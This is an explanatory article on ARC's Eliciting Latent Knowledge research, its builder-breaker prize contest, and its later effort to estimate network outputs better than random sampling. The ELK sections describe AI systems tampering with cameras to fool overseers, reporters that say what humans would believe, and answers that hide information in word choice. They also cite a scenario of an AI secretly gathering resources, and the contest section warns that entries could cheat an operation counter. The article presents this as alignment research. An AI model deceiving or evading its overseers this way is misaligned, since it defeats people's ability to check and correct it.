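Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set it out in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

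### The guarded vault

The example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and moving parts. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates it. A trained model, the *predictor*, takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video people would approve of.

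Some of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might put a fake diamond on the pedestal or a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the predicted video would look perfect. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that video without representing the fake or the picture somewhere in its calculations, and that information is its latent knowledge. If the owner could get an honest answer to "Is the diamond still in the room?", a "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody understood the trick. Extra cameras would help only until the system found a plan that faked the view from all of them.

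The obvious way to get answers is to add a *reporter*, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. People train it by rewarding the answers they believe are right. Training could then produce either of two very different reporters:

- The *direct translator* works out what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond, and reports that.
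- The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe, and reports that.

The translator and the simulator give the same answer whenever people can tell what happened. When the camera shows a convincing fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. People cannot train the reporter on such cases because they don't know the right answer. If they label a training case incorrectly, training favors the simulator, because it reproduces their mistake.

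Christiano and colleagues come close to stating the task formally. A solver receives a model and its training procedure, and must supply a version that can also answer questions. The new version must run about as fast, do the original job about as well and take about as much computation to train. Engineers can measure all three. The remaining condition is that the system never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. Nobody has a definition of "knows" that a program could apply, and Christiano and colleagues did not expect one before the problem was solved. Until then, they wrote, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment".

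### Builder and breaker

Instead of a definition, ARC uses a game with two roles. The *builder* proposes a way of training the reporter. The *breaker* describes a test case, which specifies how the predictor works internally and how people understand the world. The builder says which reporter the training should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter the training could produce instead. The builder may then ask for more detail and try to show that this counterexample is inconsistent or that the training would avoid the bad reporter. If the builder succeeds, the breaker needs a new counterexample; otherwise, the builder needs a new method.

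A test case can be very unlikely as long as it is logically consistent and physically possible. In most of the report, the predictor and the people both reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables with probabilities attached and arrows showing which variables depend on which. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A direct translator would find the points that contain diamond and check whether they lie inside the vault.

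The breaker also has to describe a clear failure, in which the model understands the question and knows the right answer but gives one that is plainly wrong. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake would qualify, but a thief replacing its atoms one at a time over many years would not, because people could argue about whether the original diamond is still there. This rule lets people with different theories of knowledge agree about the verdict, but it excludes every case on which they would disagree.

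### One proposal, repaired until it falls

The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and people supply answers only when they are sure what happened. The breaker offers the human simulator as a counterexample, since it gets all these questions right. The proposal fails because nothing in the training rules out the simulator, even though nobody has shown that training would produce it.

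The builder then looks for training cases in which the simulator would do badly. One person operates the vault and tries to fool a second person who is watching, and the operator supplies the answers. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign of these, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that simulates the observer gives a wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

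So the breaker describes a better simulator. It uses only human concepts but reasons with them more thoroughly than any person could, so it checks all hundred weaknesses and finds the ninth. It does as well as the translator on every training case. Later, the vault's AI uses a fact about transistors that no human knows to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. The simulator has no concept for this and reports that the diamond is safe.

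In the builder's next version, AI assistants run experiments and explain the results so that people might learn the missing physics. Human operators then use the new knowledge to invent harder tricks and label them correctly. Christiano and colleagues generously assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest. The breaker instead objects to the amount of work this requires. The predictor learned by *gradient descent*, a long series of small adjustments to a network's internal numbers that reduce its errors, and acquiring knowledge this way may take far less work than explaining it. For example, AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might need much more computation to train.

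A solution to ELK must use only a little more computation than the original system, since otherwise people would have an incentive to build the unsafe version instead. The assistants may therefore run out of computation while the predictor still has information that people lack. A simulator of the best-informed humans would then pass all of the training but miss any tampering that can only be detected with that information.

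In the builder's last repair, people skip the explanations and adopt whichever Bayes net best predicts the videos. But that net may have no variable for "diamond", and then the people using it can't label answers about the diamond either. Christiano and colleagues concluded from this series of failures that better training data was not enough.

They went on to penalize features of the reporter's computation that a simulator should have and a translator should not. For example, a translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a robber takes the diamond, while a simulator has to wait until the predictor has also worked out whether the video shows the theft. The builder therefore penalizes late answers. The breaker imagines a robber who first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and who will steal it only if nobody can find out. The predictor then works out what happens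 to the camera, which determines what people will believe, before it works out whether the robber takes the diamond. A reporter that answers at that point says the diamond is safe, and does so earlier than an honest reporter could answer.

### The prize contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered money to outsiders who would play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample described so far, so that the breaker would need to add something new to the test case to defeat it. The strategy did not have to solve ELK. To earn $50,000, a proposal had to be one that ARC had not considered, and it had to either seem sufficiently promising or take a new idea to break. ARC would pay amounts in between for promising ideas it had already considered, and for proposals that came with new counterexamples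 or clarified the problem.

Entrants needed to know which counterexamples counted as old, so ARC published nine features that a test case could combine:

1. The translation from the predictor's net to the human's can be extremely complicated to specify.
2. The human's net can be simpler than the predictor's by any margin.
3. The predictor's net can be any size, and a single human concept can depend on a fixed share of it, so translation can take any amount of computation.
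4. The simulator can reason well enough in the human's net at little cost, at least on any question that a human questioner would think to ask.
5. The predictor can work out what people will believe before it works out what is true.
6. The predictor's net, though huge, can have a shorter description than the human's, as when a few physical laws drive an enormous simulation.
7. The predictor can foresee tampering that looks innocent to people.
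8. Once the tampering has happened, it may be that no further action would reveal it.
9. Tampering that people can't detect may have nothing recognizably in common with tampering that they can.

The breaker can combine several of these features to make the simulator both simpler and faster than the translator, so no simple penalty for complexity or slowness works. An entrant could also argue that some of the features were impossible or contradicted one another. ARC reserved the final decision for itself and warned entrants that the rules "aren't fully precise".

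The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, which totaled $250,000 and averaged about $7,800. It also gave 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, bringing the total to $274,000. Nobody received $50,000. ARC was surprised by how many entrants had the same ideas. It had already considered most of those ideas, but it also found several new tricks and counterexamples in the proposals.

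The results credit the idea of requiring the reporter to be continuous to Sam Marks, who received the largest award in the first round, $20,000. Suppose a robber blocks the camera with a screen showing a film of the untouched diamond. In successive attempts the screen takes 1 second to go up, then half a second, then a quarter, until at the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. Very little has changed since the ninth attempt, so a translator gives nearly the same answers, while a simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". A penalty on sudden changes should therefore favor the translator.

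To apply the penalty, the builder has to define when two situations are close. The natural choice is to compare the predictor's internal states. But a predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences, and inserting "not" into one of them would barely change the list while greatly changing the world it describes. An honest reporter's answers would then have to change suddenly too.

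Other families of proposals fell in a similar way.

| Proposal | Why it might favor honesty | Possible world in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | A simulator gives the same answers whenever the video is the same | The reporter uses the state like a roll of dice to choose among stories that people would believe |
| Train reporters for a series of ever more complex predictors | An honest reporter needs only a small update at each stage | The predictor starts using an entirely new way of predicting, and simulation is the simplest way to cover it |
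| Let the predictor hand some of its work to a model of human reasoning | The model can help only if it gets a true description | The predictor describes an imaginary computer in the room, running a calculation that it wants done |

### Old counterexamples and new ones

To apply the $5,000 bar, ARC had to decide when a counterexample was new. The most common idea among the winners was to reward the reporter if its answers helped a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. An honest description of the room contains a lot of information about that state, but a reporter could also hide the information in its choice of words. ARC thought a reporter could essentially always do this, so a breaker who used this counterexample was assuming nothing new. Proposals with this weakness received at most an honorable mention.

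Some entrants dealt with the trick by allowing only a few possible answers and checking them for consistency. The breaker then had to imagine a reporter that invents facts nobody can contradict, such as events on the far side of the moon, and encodes the information in them. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption and paid prizes. Other proposals penalized a reporter for reading too much of the predictor. ARC found that the counterexample to these had the same structure as a published one but was not technically the same. It called the decision "a little bit ambiguous", but could avoid it in most cases because the proposals had other ingredients.

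The standard for winning also rose during the contest. Once ARC had posted a new counterexample in the comments, later entries had to handle it, so the same idea could deserve a prize in January but not in February.

### What a surviving proposal has shown

A worst-case method is supposed to work in every situation that cannot be ruled out, so a single counterexample refutes it. The builder–breaker game, like a search for security flaws, can therefore refute a proposal but cannot prove that it works. A proposal that survives has no known counterexample, and how strongly that supports it depends on who has looked, for how long and with what ideas. ARC's contest gave this open-ended search a clear criterion for success by asking entrants for proposals that survived a published list of counterexamples, instead of every counterexample that anyone might think of later.

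Christiano and colleagues hoped the game would end with either a method that appears to work on paper and is ready for experiments, or a test case that defeats every method they can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK ought to be possible. They never claimed that the game could certify a solution. Even the second outcome would fall short of an impossibility proof like Arrow's, because somebody could later think of another method.

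The refutations are less certain than a counterexample in mathematics, because the breaker describes a scenario instead of producing an object that a program can test. Players leave out details they consider irrelevant, much as a mathematician writes an informal proof in the belief that someone could formalize it, and sometimes a gap remains. One group of entrants wanted to compress the predictor's state until it could be used to answer questions but no longer revealed what people would believe. ARC answered that the best compression might itself involve simulating a human, but admitted it was unclear whether anyone could carry out that compression with a feasible amount of computation. The prize rules only required the breaker to make a new assumption, so if that assumption turns out to be impossible, the proposal is no longer refuted.

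### Worlds that may never exist

Almost any method fails in some imaginable world, and engineers aren't expected to build bridges that withstand every physically possible load. A breaker with this much freedom may falsely reject a method that would have worked on every AI system anyone ever builds. The Alignment Research Center concedes on its website that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

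Christiano had defended the standard in an earlier post, *My research methodology*. He imagined an AI system that plans how to win human approval, secretly gathers resources and uses them to present a false picture to the people who judge it. He thought something like this was pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain. He could see no contradiction in the story, and that was enough for him to keep looking for a method that would survive it.

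The report gives two main reasons for focusing on worst cases despite this drawback. First, a method that depends on people catching an AI system's tricks may stop working soon after systems get better at them, with little warning and little time to develop a replacement. Second, working with worst cases is faster, because a researcher can consider many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one. The researcher can also study failures that current models are too weak to show.

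Both reasons support imagining bad cases early, but they give less support to the more extreme features on ARC's list, such as gaps that can be "arbitrarily large". Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that one of their examples, in which translation passes through ever more layers of physics, could not go on forever because the physical world has finite complexity. A method that breaks down only beyond some enormous size might be safe for decades, though they would worry that nobody knows what that size is.

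They also argue that simple cases are a fair test. Real networks are much messier than a Bayes net, but it would be strange if a method that kept a messy system honest failed on one that reasoned tidily. This is plausible, though a method could depend on some regularity that trained networks share and a hand-drawn Bayes net lacks. Only experiments could show whether such a regularity exists.

### The breaker as judge

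ARC wrote the problem, supplied the counterexamples, decided which of them were new, and paid the winners. In its results, ARC acknowledged making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest. It said it had no doubt also made plenty of mistakes, which it did not have time to correct, and that the lack of a prize was not a consistent signal of a proposal's value.

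Outsiders can check part of this work. ARC published its counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90 percent of the submissions, and a reader can follow the argument that a continuous reporter fails when the predictor stores sentences. But a reader can't confirm in the same way that a proposal was promising enough for $10,000 rather than $5,000. The Clay Mathematics Institute, by contrast, waits for mathematicians around the world to accept a proof before it decides.

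Christiano and colleagues reply that they are very rarely confused about whether a strategy solves the problem or a counterexample defeats it, because they work with ideas they believe they can make precise. When they can't make an idea precise, they treat it as a failure to learn from. Their experience is good evidence that people who share ARC's outlook can play the game consistently, but weaker evidence that people who don't would reach the same verdicts. The contest did not test whether they would, since ARC did all the judging.

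The imprecision mattered less than it would have in a contest meant to certify solutions. A forum post from the time, *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, describes the contest as mostly a way for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to find researchers it might hire, and ARC itself said that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists two awards to Jacob Hilton, one of them shared. *Returning to ARC*, a later announcement by ARC's executive director, says that Hilton is ARC's vice president of research.

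### ELK since the contest

In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not announced a solution since, and nobody has proved that none exists. In 2024, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* described most of the approaches in the report as alternatives "that we are no longer pursuing".

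Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* keeps the vault example but changes the approach. The task is to tell whether the model predicts that the camera will show the diamond because the diamond is there or because somebody has tampered with the camera. ARC hopes to detect when the model predicts a familiar picture for an unfamiliar reason, without first translating everything the model has learned into human terms.

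Other researchers have studied ELK experimentally. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then fitted simple classifiers called linear probes to the models' internal activity. The probes could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one, especially in the middle layers. This is encouraging evidence about real networks, which the worst-case game deliberately sets aside. But the researchers knew the right answers, so the experiment does not show what a probe would output about facts beyond human understanding.

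The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still aims to catch failures that testing would miss. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, it describes a plan to follow the structure a model acquires during training, use that structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and train the model to lower the estimate, even if the failure has never appeared in a test. ARC no longer relies only on stories about possible worlds to measure its progress. Its estimates must also be at least as accurate as those from random sampling, according to *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an online review of alignment research.

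## Replacing a vague aim with a baseline to beat

The Alignment Research Center spent several years looking for ways to explain what a neural network does by reasoning about its internal calculations. It had, in its own words, "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress", so nobody could tell when an explanation was good enough. In 2025 it adopted one, described in *Competing with sampling*, that requires a method to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time.

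Random sampling here means running the network on randomly chosen inputs and averaging the results. It is a convenient baseline because anyone can apply it to any network, and its error shrinks at a known rate as the number of samples grows.

### Why ARC wants an average

ARC hopes to use training to lower the probability of catastrophic failure, which can be written as an average. Suppose a program *C* prints 1 if an AI model's output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The average of *C* over all the inputs the model might receive is the probability of a catastrophe. During training, a second process would look for kinds of input that raise this average. Developers would need a new estimate at every step, and if catastrophes are rare, random inputs will hardly ever produce one. A clever model might also fool *C*, which ARC treats as a separate problem.

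ARC gives an example of how knowing a model's structure could help. Suppose *C* prints 1 only when three conditions all hold, each condition holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18, so it would take about 10^18 random inputs to observe one. Someone who knew the structure could instead estimate each condition's probability from about a million inputs, 3 million in all, and multiply the results. The estimate would be rough, because each condition would turn up only about once in its million inputs, but sampling alone would give no useful estimate from the same number of inputs.

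Everything here depends on the analysis being right. If the three conditions always held together, the true probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than the estimate.

Some dangerous inputs may be impossible to sample. For example, a model might misbehave only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, one of the largest numbers in the factoring challenge. Developers can't produce that input without factoring the number, but they would still want to train the behavior away.

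Real networks will rarely have a structure as tidy as three independent conditions. ARC expects an explanation to be about as large as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible to people, so it wants an algorithm rather than a person to read the explanation and work out the average.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls its conjecture the *matching sampling principle*. It uses these symbols:

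- *M* is a network's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers, and θ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *M*(θ, *x*) is the number the network outputs when its input is *x*, a string of bits.
- π is an explanation of the network's structure. Its length can be at most a fixed multiple of the length of θ.
- ε is the tolerance. A smaller ε demands a more accurate estimate and allows more time.
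- *G* is the estimator, an algorithm that takes θ, π and ε and returns an estimate of E[*M*(θ, *x*)], the average output over random inputs.

In ARC's first version, every architecture has an estimator *G*, and every choice of θ has an explanation π, such that *G* meets three conditions for every ε:

1. *G* takes at most a fixed multiple of 1/ε² times as long as one run of the network.
2. (*G*(θ, π, ε) − E[*M*(θ, *x*)])² ≤ ε² × Var[*M*(θ, *x*)], where Var is the variance, the average squared distance of the outputs from their mean.
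3. *G* is *mechanistic*, meaning roughly that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure instead of generalizing from examples.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves. The average of *N* random outputs has an expected squared error of Var/*N*, so 1/ε² samples reduce it to ε² × Var. With ε = 0.01, for example, *G* has about as much time as 10,000 runs of the network take, and its squared error can be at most one ten-thousandth of the variance.

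In support of the conjecture, ARC argues that anything sampling can detect about a network must have a reason, which an explanation can supply. For example, suppose a small circuit outputs 1 when "*x*₁ and *x*₂" and "*x*₂ and *x*₃" are both true. Each half is true for a quarter of all inputs, so a method that treats the halves as independent estimates the average output as 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because both halves use *x*₂. Sampling gives about 1/8 but doesn't show why, whereas π can include the fact that the halves share an input.

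Some of a circuit's behavior may have no reason behind it. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but only the first 10 matter, and by chance it outputs 1 for 49 percent of the 1,024 ways to set them. Then π can identify the 10 bits, and *G* can run all 1,024 cases. If *G* has time for only 512 of them, it will do only slightly better than sampling, so ARC asks only that *G* match sampling. ARC expects that a method that matches sampling on every network would do far better on trained ones, which have more structure to exploit. This is a hope that does not follow from the principle.

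### An explanation that contains the answer

A trivial answer satisfies the first version. Any particular network has a single average output, so π can be that number, and *G* can print it. This takes almost no time and makes no error, but it explains nothing. As with 1 × 8,051 in the factoring example, the answer meets the criterion but misses the purpose of the problem.

ARC changed the question so that no single number would be enough. Banning explanations that state the answer might not have worked, because π could state it in disguise. The network now takes a second input *c*, called the context. The explanation π may depend on θ but not on *c*. After π is fixed, *c* takes a random value, and *G* has to estimate the average output for that context.

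Let *A*(*c*) be the average of *M*(θ, *c*, *x*) over random *x*, and let *V*(*c*) be the variance. The second condition becomes

E[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − *A*(*c*))²] ≤ ε² × E[*V*(*c*)],

where E is now the average over random contexts. The conditions on time and mechanism stay the same.

If *c* has 100 bits, there are about 10^30 possible contexts, each with its own answer. A list of these answers would be vastly longer than θ, so π has to contain something that helps with all of them. A list of 1,024 answers might fit if *c* had only 10 bits, but the trivial solution would still fail because the principle has to hold for every architecture, including those with long contexts.

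The estimator has to be accurate on average over contexts, but it may be inaccurate on a few. ARC could not require accuracy for every context *c*, because *c* might be the text of a computer program that the network runs on *x*. The estimator would then need to predict the average output of any program, without help from π.

Under the repaired principle, a good explanation exists, but it is of no practical use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has another version in which a second algorithm follows the network's training and builds π as it goes, taking at most a fixed multiple of the training time. ARC would consider even doubling the cost of training well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. In this version, the estimator does not have to check that π is true, because the error condition covers whatever explanations the second algorithm produces, averaged over the random choices made in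 training. Misleading explanations would therefore show up as errors.

### The undefined condition

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but explains it with an example. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the estimator tries 100 of the 2^*n* possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method should answer 100/2^*n*, because it has found no reason to expect the untried inputs to behave like the tried ones. ARC believes that if the network always outputs 1, there is a short explanation why, and the estimator may answer 1 once it has that explanation.

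As a rough test of whether a method is mechanistic, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests asking whether it avoids random sampling, though ARC admits that this isn't entirely correct. In June 2026, ARC's Michael Winer described a stricter working rule, that a mechanistic method never assumes unseen behavior resembles the behavior it has seen. The rule applies to the network, its parts and anything built from them, because otherwise a solver could build an elaborate object from the weights, sample it and call the result mechanistic. Winer warned that his account would not give readers a complete sense of the concept.

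The missing definition of "mechanistic" matters because sampling already meets the other two conditions, at least in expectation, so without the third the principle would be true but add nothing new. Two neutral readers could disagree about whether a method that mixes deduction with sampling counts, and until they agreed, nobody could refute the principle with a counterexample. ARC says its opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide its research. That may be true within a small group, but an outsider can't apply those opinions as a criterion.

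For a particular kind of network, researchers can largely avoid the word by asking for a method that beats sampling by a wide margin. A method a hundred times more efficient than simple sampling must work differently, but it might still be a better way of sampling. One reader of ARC's announcement pointed out that its baseline is the simplest kind of sampling, often called Monte Carlo, and that statisticians have many ways of choosing samples more cleverly. ARC replied that it expects mechanistic methods to beat those too.

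### Wide networks with random weights

In 2025 ARC announced that it had matched sampling on several mathematical problems. One was to estimate the chance that a random direction in space lies on the positive side of each of several random planes. Others concerned the fraction of inputs that make a random logical formula true, and the permanent of a table of random 1s and −1s (calculated like the determinant, but adding all the products instead of subtracting some).

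ARC's most important result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of network. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a table of weights, then applies a fixed function to each result, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) is about estimating the average of each output when the inputs come from a normal distribution, for networks with random weights and *n* neurons in each layer.

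The method describes the values in each layer by their *cumulants*, a series of statistics, without running the network on any input. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution. The method starts with the cumulants of the input, which are known exactly, and uses the weights to calculate those of each layer in turn. It keeps cumulants only up to some order *K*. In wide networks, a larger *K* makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

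Wu and colleagues proved that for any fixed number of layers, their best algorithm reaches a squared error proportional to ε² in time proportional to *n*/ε², where *n* is the network's width. Sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε², so the algorithm's advantage grows in proportion to the width. The theorem covers networks whose fixed function is a polynomial, and it requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/*n*². It does not give the width at which the advantage appears.

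They therefore also ran experiments on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide. With 2 hidden layers, the algorithm outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000, and with 4 by a factor of 10 to 100. With 8 hidden layers, it fell behind sampling once *K* reached 4. The algorithm was especially good at rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, its typical error was under 30 percent for probabilities a hundred times smaller than one in 5,695, which sampling would almost always estimate as zero.

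These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the new algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimized the code. Counting operations is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but someone who only wanted an answer soon might still prefer to sample.

In the same post, ARC gives the baseline much of the credit for the result. It had described the general method in 2022, but says it discovered the details that made the method accurate only because it was trying to beat sampling. A researcher content with a plausible estimate would have had little reason to look for those details. They do seem to matter, because when Wu and colleagues removed two of them in an experiment, the error no longer shrank as the network became wider.

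A network with random weights has no learned structure to explain, so the estimator in these results works without any π, and the results are not a test of the principle's claim about explanations. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer. The problem is still unsolved for very deep networks, narrow networks and networks that reuse the same weights at every step, even when the weights are random.

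### Two small trained networks

*AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents a collection of tiny trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, on which researchers can test whether they understand a network completely. The networks in the family ARC has studied longest read a sequence of numbers one at a time and give the position of the second-largest. For ARC, explaining such a network means producing a mechanistic estimate of how often it is right.

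ARC judges these estimates in two ways. The first compares squared error with the amount of computation, as in the matching sampling principle. The second, *surprise accounting*, measures in bits how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. Confirming that a parameter is positive, when it could as easily have been negative, adds one bit. The total includes every such check, plus any surprise that remains in the network's actual accuracy after the estimate. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select it, which measures how improbable training made the network.

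The 10-parameter network is small enough to do the whole count. It reads two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one, and it is wrong about once in 13,000 times. Its decision depends on the sign of *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the two numbers. The positive coefficients *a*₀ and *a*₁ take different values in different regions of the plane. ARC's count is as follows:

- It checks the signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of 4 of them is larger or smaller than 1 in size. This costs 14 bits.
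- In four regions it checks which coefficient is larger, which costs 4 bits.
- In two other regions it checks that the coefficients are equal to within one part in 2^11. This costs 11 bits for each region, or 22 in all.

These checks use 40 bits and leave almost no surprise about the error rate. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimization in training, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. But ARC did not measure that optimization, so the verdict compares a careful count with an informed guess. The result is clearer by the other measure, because the explanation predicts the accuracy to within one part in 13,000 after a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

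Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. ARC handled the 32-parameter network by exploiting approximate symmetries, but has not managed the 432-parameter one.

| | 32 parameters | 432 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the sequence | 3 | 10 |
| Hidden neurons | 4 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| Estimate compared with sampling | Roughly as efficient | No competitive estimate |
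| Surprise accounting | More or less a full understanding, though ARC is less sure of this | Not a full understanding |
| Accuracy of a network built by hand from the analysis | 99.99% | 99%, using 22 hidden neurons |

ARC found that one hidden neuron in the larger network approximately stores the largest of the numbers so far, excluding the most recent. Several others use the largest number in the sequence when one particular entry is left out. ARC extended this idea to design its own network, which does the task better than the trained one.

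Many researchers would call that an explanation, and it could have counted as one while ARC's aim was vague. It fails under the new criterion because it doesn't give a good enough estimate of the trained network's accuracy. ARC worked out the roles of only 5 of the 16 hidden neurons, and those only approximately. It can't tell how much the other neurons and the approximations matter. Someone who mainly wanted to know what kind of algorithm the network had learned might still reasonably be satisfied. ARC says its approach may not be best described as "interpretability", the usual name for research into how networks work.

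ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network as efficiently as sampling does. A program could meet this challenge by printing "95.3 percent", which is the same weakness the first version of the principle had. ARC therefore suggests adding random noise to the weights, enough to change the accuracy significantly, and measuring the average error over many noisy copies. An estimate that is right for one network by luck or prior knowledge will be wrong for most of the others. ARC would regard success on this network, or on most of the larger networks in the collection, as a major breakthrough.

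### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

A baseline that anyone can run also makes a contest possible. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) invited the public to improve on ARC's methods for networks with random weights. ARC ran the contest with AIcrowd, a platform that hosts machine learning competitions.

Each contestant submits a program that takes a network's weights and estimates the average value of each neuron in the last layer. The program may use any method, including sampling. ARC chose random networks partly because trained ones would be easier to exploit. With trained networks, contestants could use huge amounts of computation beforehand to fit a formula that predicts the answer from the weights, and that formula would be hard for a mechanistic method to beat.

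The organizers changed the networks twice. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* announced much deeper networks than in the warm-up round, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced wider and shallower ones.

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Operations allowed per network | 6.8 × 10^10 | 2.72 × 10^11 | 2^41, about 2.2 × 10^12 |

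A Phase 2 network has 16.8 million weights. One run takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 34 million operations, so the budget covers roughly 65,000 runs. The Phase 1 budget covers about the same number. A successful program therefore has to learn more from the weights than it could by running the network on 65,000 random inputs.

A software library counts the operations, so faster hardware gives no advantage. In Phase 1, contestants could compute outside this library, with a penalty based on the time taken. The organizers banned this in Phase 2 because it made the count less reliable. They had warned from the start that a program could cheat by altering the counter, a risk that grows when AI agents write the entries.

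### How the scoring works

For each network, the organizers multiply the program's squared error by the fraction of the budget it used. Lower scores are better. The fraction has a minimum, so an inaccurate program can't win by using very little computation. AIcrowd first set the minimum at 0.5, and later documentation gives 0.1. If a program exceeds the budget, the organizers replace its estimates with zeros and don't lower its score for unused computation.

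In one Phase 1 entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) reports an average squared error of 2.416 × 10^-7 and a score of 1.55 × 10^-7. The score is 64 percent of the error, so the program must have used about 64 percent of its budget. With the whole budget, the same error would have given a score of 2.416 × 10^-7.

Under this formula, simple sampling gets nearly the same score however many samples it takes. Halving the number of samples doubles the squared error but halves the budget used, and the two effects cancel unless the program reaches the minimum fraction. Sampling therefore provides a single score to beat, which was 6.47 × 10^-7 in Phase 1. skye_nygaard's entry was about four times better.

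Nobody can calculate the averages exactly, so the organizers estimate them by sampling on a much larger scale. Two contestants inferred that the reference values for Phase 1 came from about a billion samples per network. Because the reference values are estimates, even a perfect program would show a small error.

The public leaderboard used 50 fixed networks in Phase 1, and a team could submit up to 50 programs a day, so a contestant could easily end up with a program that worked better on those networks than on others. For the final ranking, each team chooses one program, and the organizers run it on new networks generated from a private seed. If two programs' scores are too close to rank, the organizers generate more networks until the difference is clearer.

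### A separate prize for ideas

In Phase 2, ARC awards first, second and third prizes of $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000 based solely on score. At its own discretion, ARC also awards a prize for the best algorithmic contribution, worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2.

A program can get an excellent score without giving the Alignment Research Center (ARC) any ideas it can use on trained networks. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC is less interested in methods that depend heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants, careful performance optimization, or code that a language model has optimized until nobody can follow it. It plans to start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries and look for the one whose new mechanistic ideas improved performance the most. A sampling method can still win if it is based on an interesting observation about the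 network's structure.

So ARC still has to judge what "mechanistic" means, but only for the prize for ideas. Contestants can predict from the published rules how the score prizes will be awarded, but they have to trust ARC's judgment on the prize for ideas. That prize also gives them a reason to publish their methods. A team competing on score alone does best to keep its method secret, and ARC would then learn which program won but not why.

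### Sampling leads after Phase 1

In the warm-up round, which used networks with 8 layers, the best entries seemed to be variants of ARC's own cumulant method, combined with trained networks that took its estimates as input. AIcrowd reported that in Phase 1, which used 32 layers, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling.

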